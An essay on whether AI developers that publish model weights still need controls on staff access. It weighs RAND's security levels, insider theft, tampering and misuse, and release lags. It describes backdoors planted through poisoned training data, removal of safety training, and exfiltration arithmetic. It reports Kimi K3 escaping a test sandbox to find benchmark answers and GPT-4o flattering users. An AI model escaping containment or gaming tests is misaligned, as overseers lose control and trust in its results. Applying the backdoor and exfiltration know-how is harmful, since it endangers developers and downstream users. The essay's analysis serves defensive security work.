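# Does Publishing Model Weights Make Controls on Staff Access to Them Unnecessary?

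## What open weights are and what controls on staff access are for

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that make the model work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba among the developers that publish weights. OpenAI sells access to its strongest models but has also released open-weight ones. A developer that keeps its weights private has reason to restrict which employees can read, copy, change or run them, because the weights could be stolen. Preventing theft is only one purpose of these restrictions, so a developer that publishes its weights may also have reason to restrict staff access.

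### Weights and checkpoints

A large language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program measures the error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the numbers hold whatever the model has learned. They are stored in one or more ordinary computer files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

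Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At 2024 prices, running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Someone who steals the weights avoids paying for the data, the research and the months of computing. They would still need the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation), which RAND thought a thief might work out from the weights themselves, and machines to run the model.

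Developers train a model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages in unusual detail for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. A second stage, on 100 billion tokens, improved its mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a third trained it to handle long documents. The result was a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches the model to behave like one, to reason through problems and to refuse harmful requests. For this, Ai2 used worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to a correct result. For the version with 32 billion weights, training the base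 model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, and post-training took about nine more days.

During training, the software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint lets the developer resume training after a crash, but it is also a model that someone can run, study or train further. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of November 30, 2026, announced five small models with a total of 1,707 checkpoints, mostly one per 1,000 training steps.

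Checkpoints of the same model can differ considerably in capability. According to an update to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the institute continued the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-weight reasoning model for another 21 days after the first release. Scores rose by more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and by more than 5 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Ai2 published the new weights in December 2025 as Olmo 3.1.

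### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's products or its API (the connection over which other companies' software sends requests), if they can use it at all. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes such a model as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text, perhaps after running several models and filters in sequence. The paper defines an open-weight model as one for which the developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

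Publishing a model's weights also means the developer can no longer withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because other people already had copies on their own machines. They can also switch off any filters that came with the model and train it further to stop it refusing requests.

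An open-weight release may leave out most of what went into the model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba published its reasoning model Qwen 3 32B but not the base model it was built on. A fully open model comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well. Ai2's OLMo line is the best-known example. The paper that began it, *OLMo* (2024), came with more than 500 checkpoints and the entire pre-training corpus, and Olmo 3 added the data for every later stage. Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus are also fully open, but few organisations release all of this for models of any size.

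### Insiders and the usual controls

An insider is a person with authorised access to a developer's systems, such as an employee, contractor or executive, whatever their intent. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) collects the definitions that US agencies use, which cover careless insiders as well as spies. It argues that AI models should count as insiders too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that foreign states recruit staff inside US technology companies, and that impostors take remote IT jobs under stolen identities.

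Insiders need access to do their work, so a company cannot shut them out entirely. The usual controls narrow that access or require it to go through a second person or a machine.

- Need-to-know permissions open to each employee only the files and systems that the job requires.
- Two-person approval means that a sensitive action, such as a change to the code that handles weights, goes ahead only after a colleague has agreed to it.
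- Logging records which account opened, copied or changed a file, and when. A log is worth most when the people it covers cannot edit it.
- Limits on copying block large transfers out of the place where the weights sit, or slow them down.
- A monitored interface lets staff send prompts to a model, or run approved operations on it, without ever holding the file. Software or colleagues watch the traffic.

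Limits on copying work because weights are large files. RAND suggested letting a researcher take out one gigabyte of results a month. A researcher who used the whole allowance to steal a one-terabyte model would need more than 80 years. Fifty researchers acting together would need 20 months, or about five if they first compressed the weights from 16 bits each to 4, which often leaves a model usable. The limit protects smaller models much less. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, and one person could carry it out in four months. RAND acknowledged that the method might no longer be workable if much smaller models became dangerous.

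### Four jobs

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists three things that a rogue employee or contractor might do with an internal model: misuse it, take it out of the company, or maliciously modify it. Defences against one of these can be useless against another. In all three cases, the company also has to find out afterwards who did what.

Confidentiality means keeping weights from people who should not have them. Suppose an engineer has accepted a job with a competitor and, in her last week, copies the weights of an unreleased model to a private server. Stricter permissions might have kept her from accessing the file. A limit on copying would have stopped the transfer, or slowed it enough for somebody to notice.

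Integrity means that nobody alters the weights without authorisation. For example, a contractor who prepares training data could slip in a few hundred documents that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain bank. Hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor. Limits on copying the weights would not prevent this, because no file leaves the company, but requiring a colleague to approve the data might. Sabotage can also be cruder. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, mentions an intern who allegedly disrupted model training by tampering with code. Little is public about the case, for which the report relies on Reuters and a Chinese news source.

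Controls on staff access also address misuse of models that staff are entitled to run. Some staff work with models more powerful than any on sale. Others work with helpful-only variants, which follow instructions without refusing harmful requests and are usually made for testing. A tester could ask such a variant how to break into a former employer's network. He would not be copying or changing the model, so only a monitored interface that flags the requests, or a permission that lapses when the test ends, would hinder him.

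One of the four jobs of access controls is to keep a record of what staff do. Suppose twelve people can replace the checkpoint that a company is about to release, and one of them uploads the wrong file without realizing it. The model begins to fail tests it had passed. A good log lets the company find the upload in minutes, rather than having to suspect all twelve people with no way to tell an accident from sabotage. Logs can also deter misuse if staff know about them, and RAND advises companies to tell employees that their interactions with the weights are monitored.

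### RAND's security levels

Much of the vocabulary for discussing these controls comes from RAND's 2024 report. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by capability. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the class of attacker it should withstand. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

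| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff; a log of who opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of weights; caps on the number of people with access; approval by several people for copying |
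| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Close vetting and some monitoring of people with direct access; a delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the code that guards the weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Nobody works with the system alone |

RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3. RAND left insiders out of SL2 even though it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a company could fully meet SL2 and still be vulnerable to its own engineers.

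At SL3, authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly, but RAND gives them three other ways to work with them. They can call functions that the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse. They can run any code on a machine that lets data out only very slowly. Or they can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the restricted machine, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Every full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. All employees undergo background checks, and those with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. For SL4, RAND's model is the US Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people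 who handle nuclear weapons.

Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. In either case, restricting access hinders research. RAND conceded that much existing practice does not meet SL3, including the use of popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), because these tools give full access to the weights.

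RAND offered the levels as benchmarks and said they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. They do not show what any company does today, and legal duties to protect weights come from other sources. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* later developed requirements for the top level, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapted the levels to know-how, which is not stored in any single file.

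RAND's original framework covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It sets integrity aside, although it notes that one SL3 measure, regular comparison of security software with a trusted master copy, could serve integrity too. It also excludes models that are already public, because there is "no longer value in securing specific copies" of them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise explained RAND's levels only for closed weights and called open weights a different situation. RAND's exclusion is hard to dispute where theft is concerned, since anyone can download a public model. But it does not cover a developer's unpublished checkpoints, and it leaves open whether the other three jobs still need doing.

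## The argument that published weights need no guarding

From RAND's exclusion of public models it is a short step to thinking that a company which publishes weights need not control its staff's access to weights at all. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Access controls exist to stop weights reaching outsiders.
2. Published weights have already reached outsiders.
3. This developer publishes the weights that matter.
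4. Controls cost money and slow research.

If all four hold, the developer has little reason to keep its access controls.

### Who has made the argument

People assume this argument more often than they defend it. The closest thing to an open defence is *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* (Muffett, 2025), a reply to RAND's report by the security engineer Alec Muffett. He thought RAND's recommendations, which included insider-threat programmes and giving fewer people access, might suit a company's HR database but were "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. His evidence was the history of Unix, AT&T's operating system. Universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under severe legal restrictions, which people largely ignored. This lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, whose code is free to all, became a credible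 replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix later died out. Muffett expected the same to happen with weights. He noted that less than two years after the first leak of a large company's model, people were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers.

Muffett was urging companies that keep their weights closed to publish them. He did not discuss how a company that already publishes should handle staff access to weights. He also advised companies to innovate fast enough to stay ahead of everyone else, and a company that is ahead has something worth stealing, at least for a while.

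Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a better-known case in a July 2024 letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. In a passage that Maginative's *The Illusion of Open Source AI* reprints, he argued that closing American models to keep them from China would not work and would only disadvantage the US and its allies. He wrote that rival states are great at espionage, that a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively easy to steal, and that most technology companies are far from operating in a way that would make theft harder. He was defending Meta's decision to publish, and he did not propose that Meta stop controlling its employees' access. In August 2026, when Meta released another open model, Muse Glimmer, he opposed restricting access to foreign open models and wanted the government to remove hurdles for American ones, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open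 source AI models again* (2026).

US guidance is compatible with this argument but does not make it. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes an objective to protect the model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)". According to the draft, only some models pose enough risk of misuse to warrant careful storage. A developer could reasonably conclude that a model whose weights it is about to publish is not one of them.

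### Theft as the purpose of access controls

People can easily come to believe premise 1, that controls exist to keep weights from outsiders, by reading what companies and researchers write. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found that in each one the developer committed to securing weights to prevent theft. RAND's report is also about theft.

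But Nevo and colleagues chose that subject to keep the report manageable, and wrote that protecting integrity and guarding against misuse of legitimate access are also important. NIST separates unauthorised access, where someone gets into a system without permission, from unauthorised use, where someone misuses access the developer gave them. The tester who asks a helpful-only variant for help with a break-in is engaging in unauthorised use, even though nothing has reached an outsider.

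A control can also protect against more than the threat it was meant for. NIST recommends two-party control to protect against insiders who might leak a model, but the same rule would hinder an insider who wanted to replace the model with an altered one. A company that abolished the rule, reasoning that it had no secrets left, would also lose this protection against tampering.

Someone who accepts all this could still make the weaker claim that most of the benefit of these controls comes from preventing theft. This may well be true for a company with a valuable closed model. Whether a company that publishes its weights should still pay for the controls then depends on how large the other benefits are compared with the cost.

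### What publication settles

Premise 2 is true, and publication is permanent. After release, a thief gains nothing by taking the file, whether for commercial or dangerous uses. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reported that his research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Anyone who downloaded the model could have done the same.

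The reasoning extends, in a weaker form, to weights that nobody has published. Theft matters only as far as the stolen model is better than what the thief could already download. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee examined the possible motives and found several of them weak. A state that stole a model could not undercut the developer's prices, because it would lack the computing power and economies of scale. It would learn the model's architecture but little about how to train the next one. It might sell the weights to another government for $100 million or more, but not if open models were only a couple of months behind. Researchers who favour open models use the same comparison. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others, who called the critical question the marginal risk of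 open models, meaning the risk they add to that of closed models or existing technology. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models exempts a model from its security commitment on similar grounds.

Premise 2 does not cover the time before publication. Until release, the weights are as secret as those of any closed model. Banerjee thought a thief would gain most from a model that was still under development or used only inside the company. His example was a hypothetical model that made AI research five times faster, which a lagging country could steal and use for its own research.

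Developers known for publishing weights have already had leaks of weights they had not meant to circulate. Nevo and colleagues cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024 as examples of leaks of leading models. The companies' own staff were apparently not to blame in either case. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer.

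### Whether the developer publishes the weights that matter

Premise 3 is false of some of the best-known companies that publish weights, so it has to be checked for each company. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* recounts that in July 2026 more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed a letter supporting open weights. OpenAI signed it but still keeps its best model to itself. The same essay put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open model.

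Meta evidently did not think that publishing some weights removed the reason to guard others. Three months after publishing Llama 2, it promised in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit to treat unreleased frontier weights as core intellectual property, give access only to people whose jobs required it, and run a robust programme for detecting insider threats (Meta, 2023). Its later safety framework, according to *Meta Takes a Cautionary Approach With AI Policy Document*, would restrict any model that reached "critical risk" to a small number of experts. These promises do not show what Meta's staff could actually do.

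The conclusion could still be defended with an argument from Zuckerberg's letter. If adversaries will steal the better models anyway, guarding them is futile whether or not the developer has published them. His description of the companies' security was fair when he wrote it. Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in February 2024 that most laboratories were between RAND's SL2 and SL3, far short of what would stop a leading state. Unlike Zuckerberg, he concluded from this that companies and governments should invest much more in security.

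Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives reasons in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* to think the investment could work. He agrees that a company cannot keep all its ideas secret, since an employee can carry one out in their head, but weight files are large enough for limits on copying to work. He also points to the private keys that underpin secure internet connections. Their owners routinely keep them safe while the whole world relies on them, even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

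Investors also do not behave as if theft were inevitable. In *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, Jordan observed that nobody should want to pay for building the first very powerful AI if several governments were sure to steal it, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. This is weak evidence, as Jordan partly recognised, because people also invest in open models, which they know others will copy, so they may expect to profit despite theft.

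Even if the leading intelligence services can take whatever they want, most insiders do not work for them. An engineer leaving for a competitor has only her own skills and a few weeks, and ordinary limits on copying may well stop her. Being unable to stop spies from stealing weights is also no reason to drop controls against tampering.

### The cost of controls

Premise 4 is true, and Brundage explains why it matters so much to companies. The main drawback of controls is delay. If fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute, and if a company divides up information about its models, fewer people look at each problem. Staff resent even standard measures such as company phones. When Brundage wrote, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company could not have sustained a measure that slowed research by half or drove researchers to a rival.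 Ladish guessed that full protection against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget.

Those are the drawbacks of the strictest regime, though. Having two people approve a new release takes a few minutes of a colleague's time. Brundage also noted that almost all uses of a model, even by the company's own researchers, need no direct access to the weights. Publishing reduces the burden further, because researchers can freely use debugging and interpretability tools on the released model, even those that need the whole file, and the restrictions need to cover only what the company has kept back.

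### A simple model with invented numbers

The premises leave a question of amounts, which a small model makes easier to see. Over a year, the benefit of a set of controls on one model is

benefit = (c × G) + (t × T) + (m × M)

Here c is the fall in the chance that someone copies the weights without permission, and G is the capability gap, which is the model's lead over the best one anyone can download, converted into money. The terms t and m are the falls in the chance of tampering and of staff misusing the model inside the company, and T and M are the harm each would do. This form is common, and NIST likewise asks developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of each harm and to count only what a model adds to the tools that wrongdoers already have.

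All the figures in the table are invented. Each month of lead is worth $50 million. The closed model is six months ahead of anything public, and the publisher's next model is three months ahead.

| Benefit from less | Closed model | Same model, published | Publisher's next model, unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.03 × $300m = $9m | $0 | 0.03 × $150m = $4.5m |
| Tampering | 0.006 × $500m = $3m | $3m | $3m |
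| Misuse by staff | 0.01 × $100m = $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Total | $13m | $4m | $8.5m |

Now suppose that limits on reading and copying weights cost $4 million a year and reduce only copying, while two-person approval and logs cost $1 million and reduce only tampering and misuse. For the published model, the argument is right that limits on copying waste $4 million, but approval and logs still return $4 million for the $1 million spent. For the next model, both sets of controls are worth more than they cost. With these figures, limits on copying are worth having for any unreleased model that is more than about 80 days ahead of the public ones.

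Publishing weights sets the copying term to zero only for the published file. If spies will get the weights anyway, c is close to zero, and if open models are nearly as good, G is close to zero. Either condition would remove the copying term without changing the other two terms.

Most of the benefit of preventing tampering comes before release, because an insider cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded. After release, he could still replace the file on the official download page or the copy that the company runs for its own customers. The misuse term may shrink when the weights become public, because an employee could often do the same harm with a copy downloaded at home. Setting that term to zero would leave $3 million in the middle column, still more than the $1 million cost.

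The result depends heavily on T, and nobody has good figures for T or t, partly because successful tampering may go unnoticed. If T were $50 million instead of $500 million, the tampering term would be $0.3 million. If there were also no misuse term, even approval and logs would cost more than they saved. The argument could therefore be right for a small research model that few people use.

### Private incentive and public interest

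"Little reason to keep the controls" can mean that the developer would gain little from them, or that society would. The first can be true even if the second is false.

Suppose the developer in the table gives its model away and thousands of firms use it to write software. A contractor hides a backdoor in the weights before release, and criminals exploit the insecure code that results. The harm totals $500 million, of which the developer bears $50 million in repairs and lost reputation, and the firms and their customers bear the rest. Suppose also that the developer would bear $20 million of the $100 million harm from misuse by staff. Its private benefit from approval and logs is then 0.006 × $50 million plus 0.01 × $20 million, or $0.5 million a year. A developer that considers only its own costs and benefits will drop these controls because they cost $1 million, even though they provide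 society with $4 million of protection.

Brundage described the same problem for security in general. The public may never learn of a breach, and then it harms users and national security but not the company. Ladish added that competition makes the problem worse, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind those that don't. He thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. Both were discussing theft from closed developers. The incentive to prevent tampering with a free model may be even weaker, because its users pay the developer nothing and can run it without the developer knowing who they are.

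A company may also want to guard its weights when society has less reason to want it to. If its model is only slightly better than the free ones, its revenue may depend on that small lead, while the public would lose little if the model leaked. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that better security could also push countries to race for very powerful AI. If a rival can steal the winner's weights, the country that gets there first will not be ahead for long. Winning is then worth less and losing is less of a disaster, so both sides have less reason to rush. The post offers this only as one plausible effect and does not claim that security does more harm than good. Its argument concerns theft of the strongest models by rival states and gives no reason to tolerate backdoors.

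### A fully open project

The argument is strongest for a fully open project, such as Ai2's OLMo. A project could go slightly further than Ai2 by publishing each checkpoint as soon as the software saves it, along with all the training data and code, and keeping no stronger model in reserve. Premise 3 would then be true, and the capability gap would be zero for every file on the project's servers. Real projects fall a little short of this, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.1. But a thief would gain only a few weeks' use of a model before its release, so limits on who may read or copy the weights would achieve almost nothing.

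Developers who publish a model's weights still need to control who can change them. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post about auditing AI models, treats the risk in a model as a problem of integrity, not confidentiality. Its remedies are a reliable record of where the weights came from, training that others can reproduce, and evidence of any tampering with the file.

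Openness helps with all of these. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argues that nobody can trust a model from a little-known developer without being able to inspect its training data. A fully open project allows that inspection, but somebody still has to do it, and the data run to trillions of tokens.

If an insider altered the weights themselves after training, the data would show no trace of it. The published data and code would no longer produce the published weights, but only someone who repeated the training could discover this. For the largest Olmo 3 model, that would take weeks on a large cluster of chips, and small differences in how the chips do arithmetic usually make two runs diverge slightly even without tampering. Frequent checkpoints make the job more manageable, because an outsider can repeat the training between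 two of them and see whether the results roughly agree. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can confirm only that a user has the same file the project uploaded. If an insider altered the weights before the project computed the checksum, the checksum will match the altered file.

So the project can let anyone read its weights while letting only a few people change them. Linux, which Muffett held up as the victory of openness, works this way. Anyone may read and copy its source code, but only a limited group of maintainers can change the official version. A fully open AI project could do the same by requiring a second person to approve each release and each change to the training data, securing its account on the site that hosts the files, and logging who uploaded what.

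Publishing the weights nearly eliminates misuse by staff as a separate concern, because the public can then run everything that the staff can. But employees still have access to the project's chips, and someone with a thousand of them can run or retrain a public model on a scale that few downloaders could afford. The project therefore has reason to record who uses the chips, even though it has no reason to hide the weights.

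## Versions of a published model that stay inside the company

A developer produces many versions of each model and publishes only one or a few. Premise 3 of the argument, that the developer publishes the weights that matter, depends on treating a model as a single file. Even the file the developer intends to publish is secret until its release. Other versions do not refuse the requests that the published model refuses, and staff may have trained some of them to be as dangerous as possible, to learn what a malicious downloader could achieve. How much an insider would gain by taking one of these versions depends largely on whether an outsider could make the same thing from the published file.

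### Two early leaks

A developer that plans to give away a model's weights loses little money if they leak early, but it can no longer decide whether to release them, when, or after which tests.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Only researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for a copy of the weights. Meta decided case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over a file-sharing network. Meta kept approving researchers. It also sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the weights or software for downloading them, but this did not remove the copies people already had. In July, more than four months after the leak, Meta published the next generation, Llama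 2, for almost anyone to use.

The Mistral leak came to light at the end of January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through its API. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the file came from his company. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mensch suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider giving credit, but Mistral did not publicly demand the file's removal.

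Apparently neither leak came from the developer's own staff, so the two cases show little about how often employees steal models. They show that one person with a copy can release a model without the company's approval, and that giving early copies to researchers and customers increases the number of people who could do so. Mistral could treat its leak as minor because the model was old, and neither leaked model could do much damage by 2026 standards.

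### How long weights stay unpublished

The release lag is the time between when a model is ready for use inside the company and when the company publishes the weights. Outsiders rarely know when the lag begins, but they can measure the time from the model's announcement to the publication of its weights, which gives a minimum for the lag.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI recently released a model's weights 12 days after launching the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model on October 23, 2026. Customers could use it immediately through Moonshot's apps and API, and the company promised the weights by November 4. The weights came out that day, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day. Moonshot had launched its previous model, Kimi K3, on July 16 and scheduled the weights for July 27, 11 days later.

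Other developers have waited much less or much longer before publishing a model's weights. OpenAI announced gpt-oss and published its weights on the same day, August 5, 2025. That month, Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as the company's best model of 2024.

Measured from its announcement, gpt-oss was published with no lag, but OpenAI had held a nearly finished version for weeks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described safety tests that OpenAI ran on a near-final checkpoint before the release. An outside group finished its part of the testing before Moonshot released Kimi K2 on July 11, 2025. The checkpoint therefore existed at least 25 days before publication, and probably longer, since the researchers needed time to retrain it and run the tests. Also on July 11, OpenAI's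 chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release, planned for the following week, to allow more safety tests.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was also in use inside Moonshot before its launch. The announcement describes an internal project in which the model built a simulator of human walking over 167 separate assignments and 420 reviews. Moonshot did not say how long the project took.

A worked example shows how much of the time a publisher has something to guard. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every 120 days and publishes each one 60 days later. For the first 60 days of each cycle its newest model is secret, and for the next 60 anyone can download it. The newest model is therefore unpublished half the time. In general,

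share of time unpublished = release lag ÷ days between models

as long as the lag is shorter than the interval. If it is longer, the laboratory always has at least one finished model that nobody outside can download.

Moonshot launched K3 and K3.1 Pro 99 days apart. At that pace, if it published each model's weights 12 days after announcing the model, its newest model would be unpublished 12 percent of the time. If K3.1 Pro was ready four weeks before the announcement, which is only a guess, the lag was 40 days and the share rises to 40 percent.

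Unfinished models can also be stronger than the published one. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. At some point during that training, a checkpoint became better than K3, the model Moonshot had published. A laboratory that trains continuously will nearly always have such a checkpoint, so it would gain little by lifting its controls when it releases a model. It would need them again within weeks for the next model, if it didn't already need them for checkpoints in training.

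### What developers do before releasing the weights

Delaying publication of a model's weights is useful for testing. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends that developers consider releasing models in stages. A developer would first offer a model through its own service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights last. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer can still change its safeguards or release plan in response to what it sees.

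While K3's weights were still unpublished, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI assessed the model. CAISI (2026) published the results on July 23, four days before the planned release. The two institutes had K3 attack a simulated corporate network, which required 32 steps. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot went ahead with the release, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported. If the institutes had found that K3 was better at hacking than every other model, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

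Problems found after the weights are published are harder to deal with. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August K3 escaped from an isolated test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then people had downloaded the weights, and Moonshot could not recall them.

An early leak has the same effect as skipping the remaining tests. How much that matters depends on what the tests might have found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one planned release in twenty proves too dangerous to publish, and that publishing it would do $200 million of harm. Being able to cancel releases then prevents an average of $10 million of harm per model. Controls that cut the chance of an early leak by 3 percentage points would prevent $300,000 of expected harm, which is less than they would cost. If the harm were $20 billion,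 the same controls would prevent $30 million. The safety case for secrecy before a planned release therefore depends on rare models that could do very great harm, and a developer may not know that it has one until the tests are over.

### Versions without refusals

When a model refuses a dangerous question, testers cannot tell whether it could have answered correctly. The published gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it refused to answer. Companies therefore test versions that do not refuse.

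Training produces some of these versions, because every model passes through checkpoints that have not yet had safety training. Only some developers publish their base models. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, states that the company typically assesses risk on a version of the model without safety mitigations.

Mitigations can reduce a model's risk enough to decide whether a company releases it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) assesses the model with and without them. Without mitigations, Meta could not rule out that the model reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological threats and for cyberattacks. With several layers of mitigations, Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model. Some protections may be filters on what users send and receive, which are separate from the weights,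 so a thief who took only the weights would have a model without those filters.

Helpful-only variants are the other source. A developer makes one by taking a model that has learned to refuse requests and training it to comply. Wallace and colleagues did this to gpt-oss. Afterwards it refused almost none of the unsafe requests in their tests and did as well as before on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For comparison, they also used a helpful-only variant of o3, a stronger closed model. OpenAI therefore had helpful-only variants of both a closed model and a model it was about to publish.

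Unreleased versions may also be better than the published one at ordinary tasks. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025. According to Fortune (2026), it later admitted that it had raised the model's benchmark scores by using specialised versions it had not released. A competitor might have wanted these versions more than the public one, but probably not much more, since Llama 4 was poorly received.

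### Versions trained to be as dangerous as possible

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tried to estimate how much harm the model could do if someone misused it. Wallace and colleagues argued that testing whether a model, as released, refuses harmful requests misses the main danger, because a determined attacker will retrain it. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve a model but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. They then retrained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's most effective training methods.

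The researchers worked on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks the risk that a model could improve AI systems by itself, but they left this out because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level. In each field they removed the model's refusals, trained it further on relevant tasks and compared it with other models, mainly o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

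The extra training made a clear difference in biology. On the test where the published model scored zero, the retrained version did better than human experts, though it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 on one, by one point, and did worse on the other three. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the retrained version roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

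The training did little to improve performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time.

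OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. This helped OpenAI decide to publish. The comparison with other open models is less certain because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models, including DeepSeek's, and so probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. They also warned that their training data were limited and that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss.

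OpenAI did not release the retrained versions. Unless it deleted them, it still has versions of gpt-oss that would be more useful for biological misuse than the model it released, even if they fall short of its threshold.

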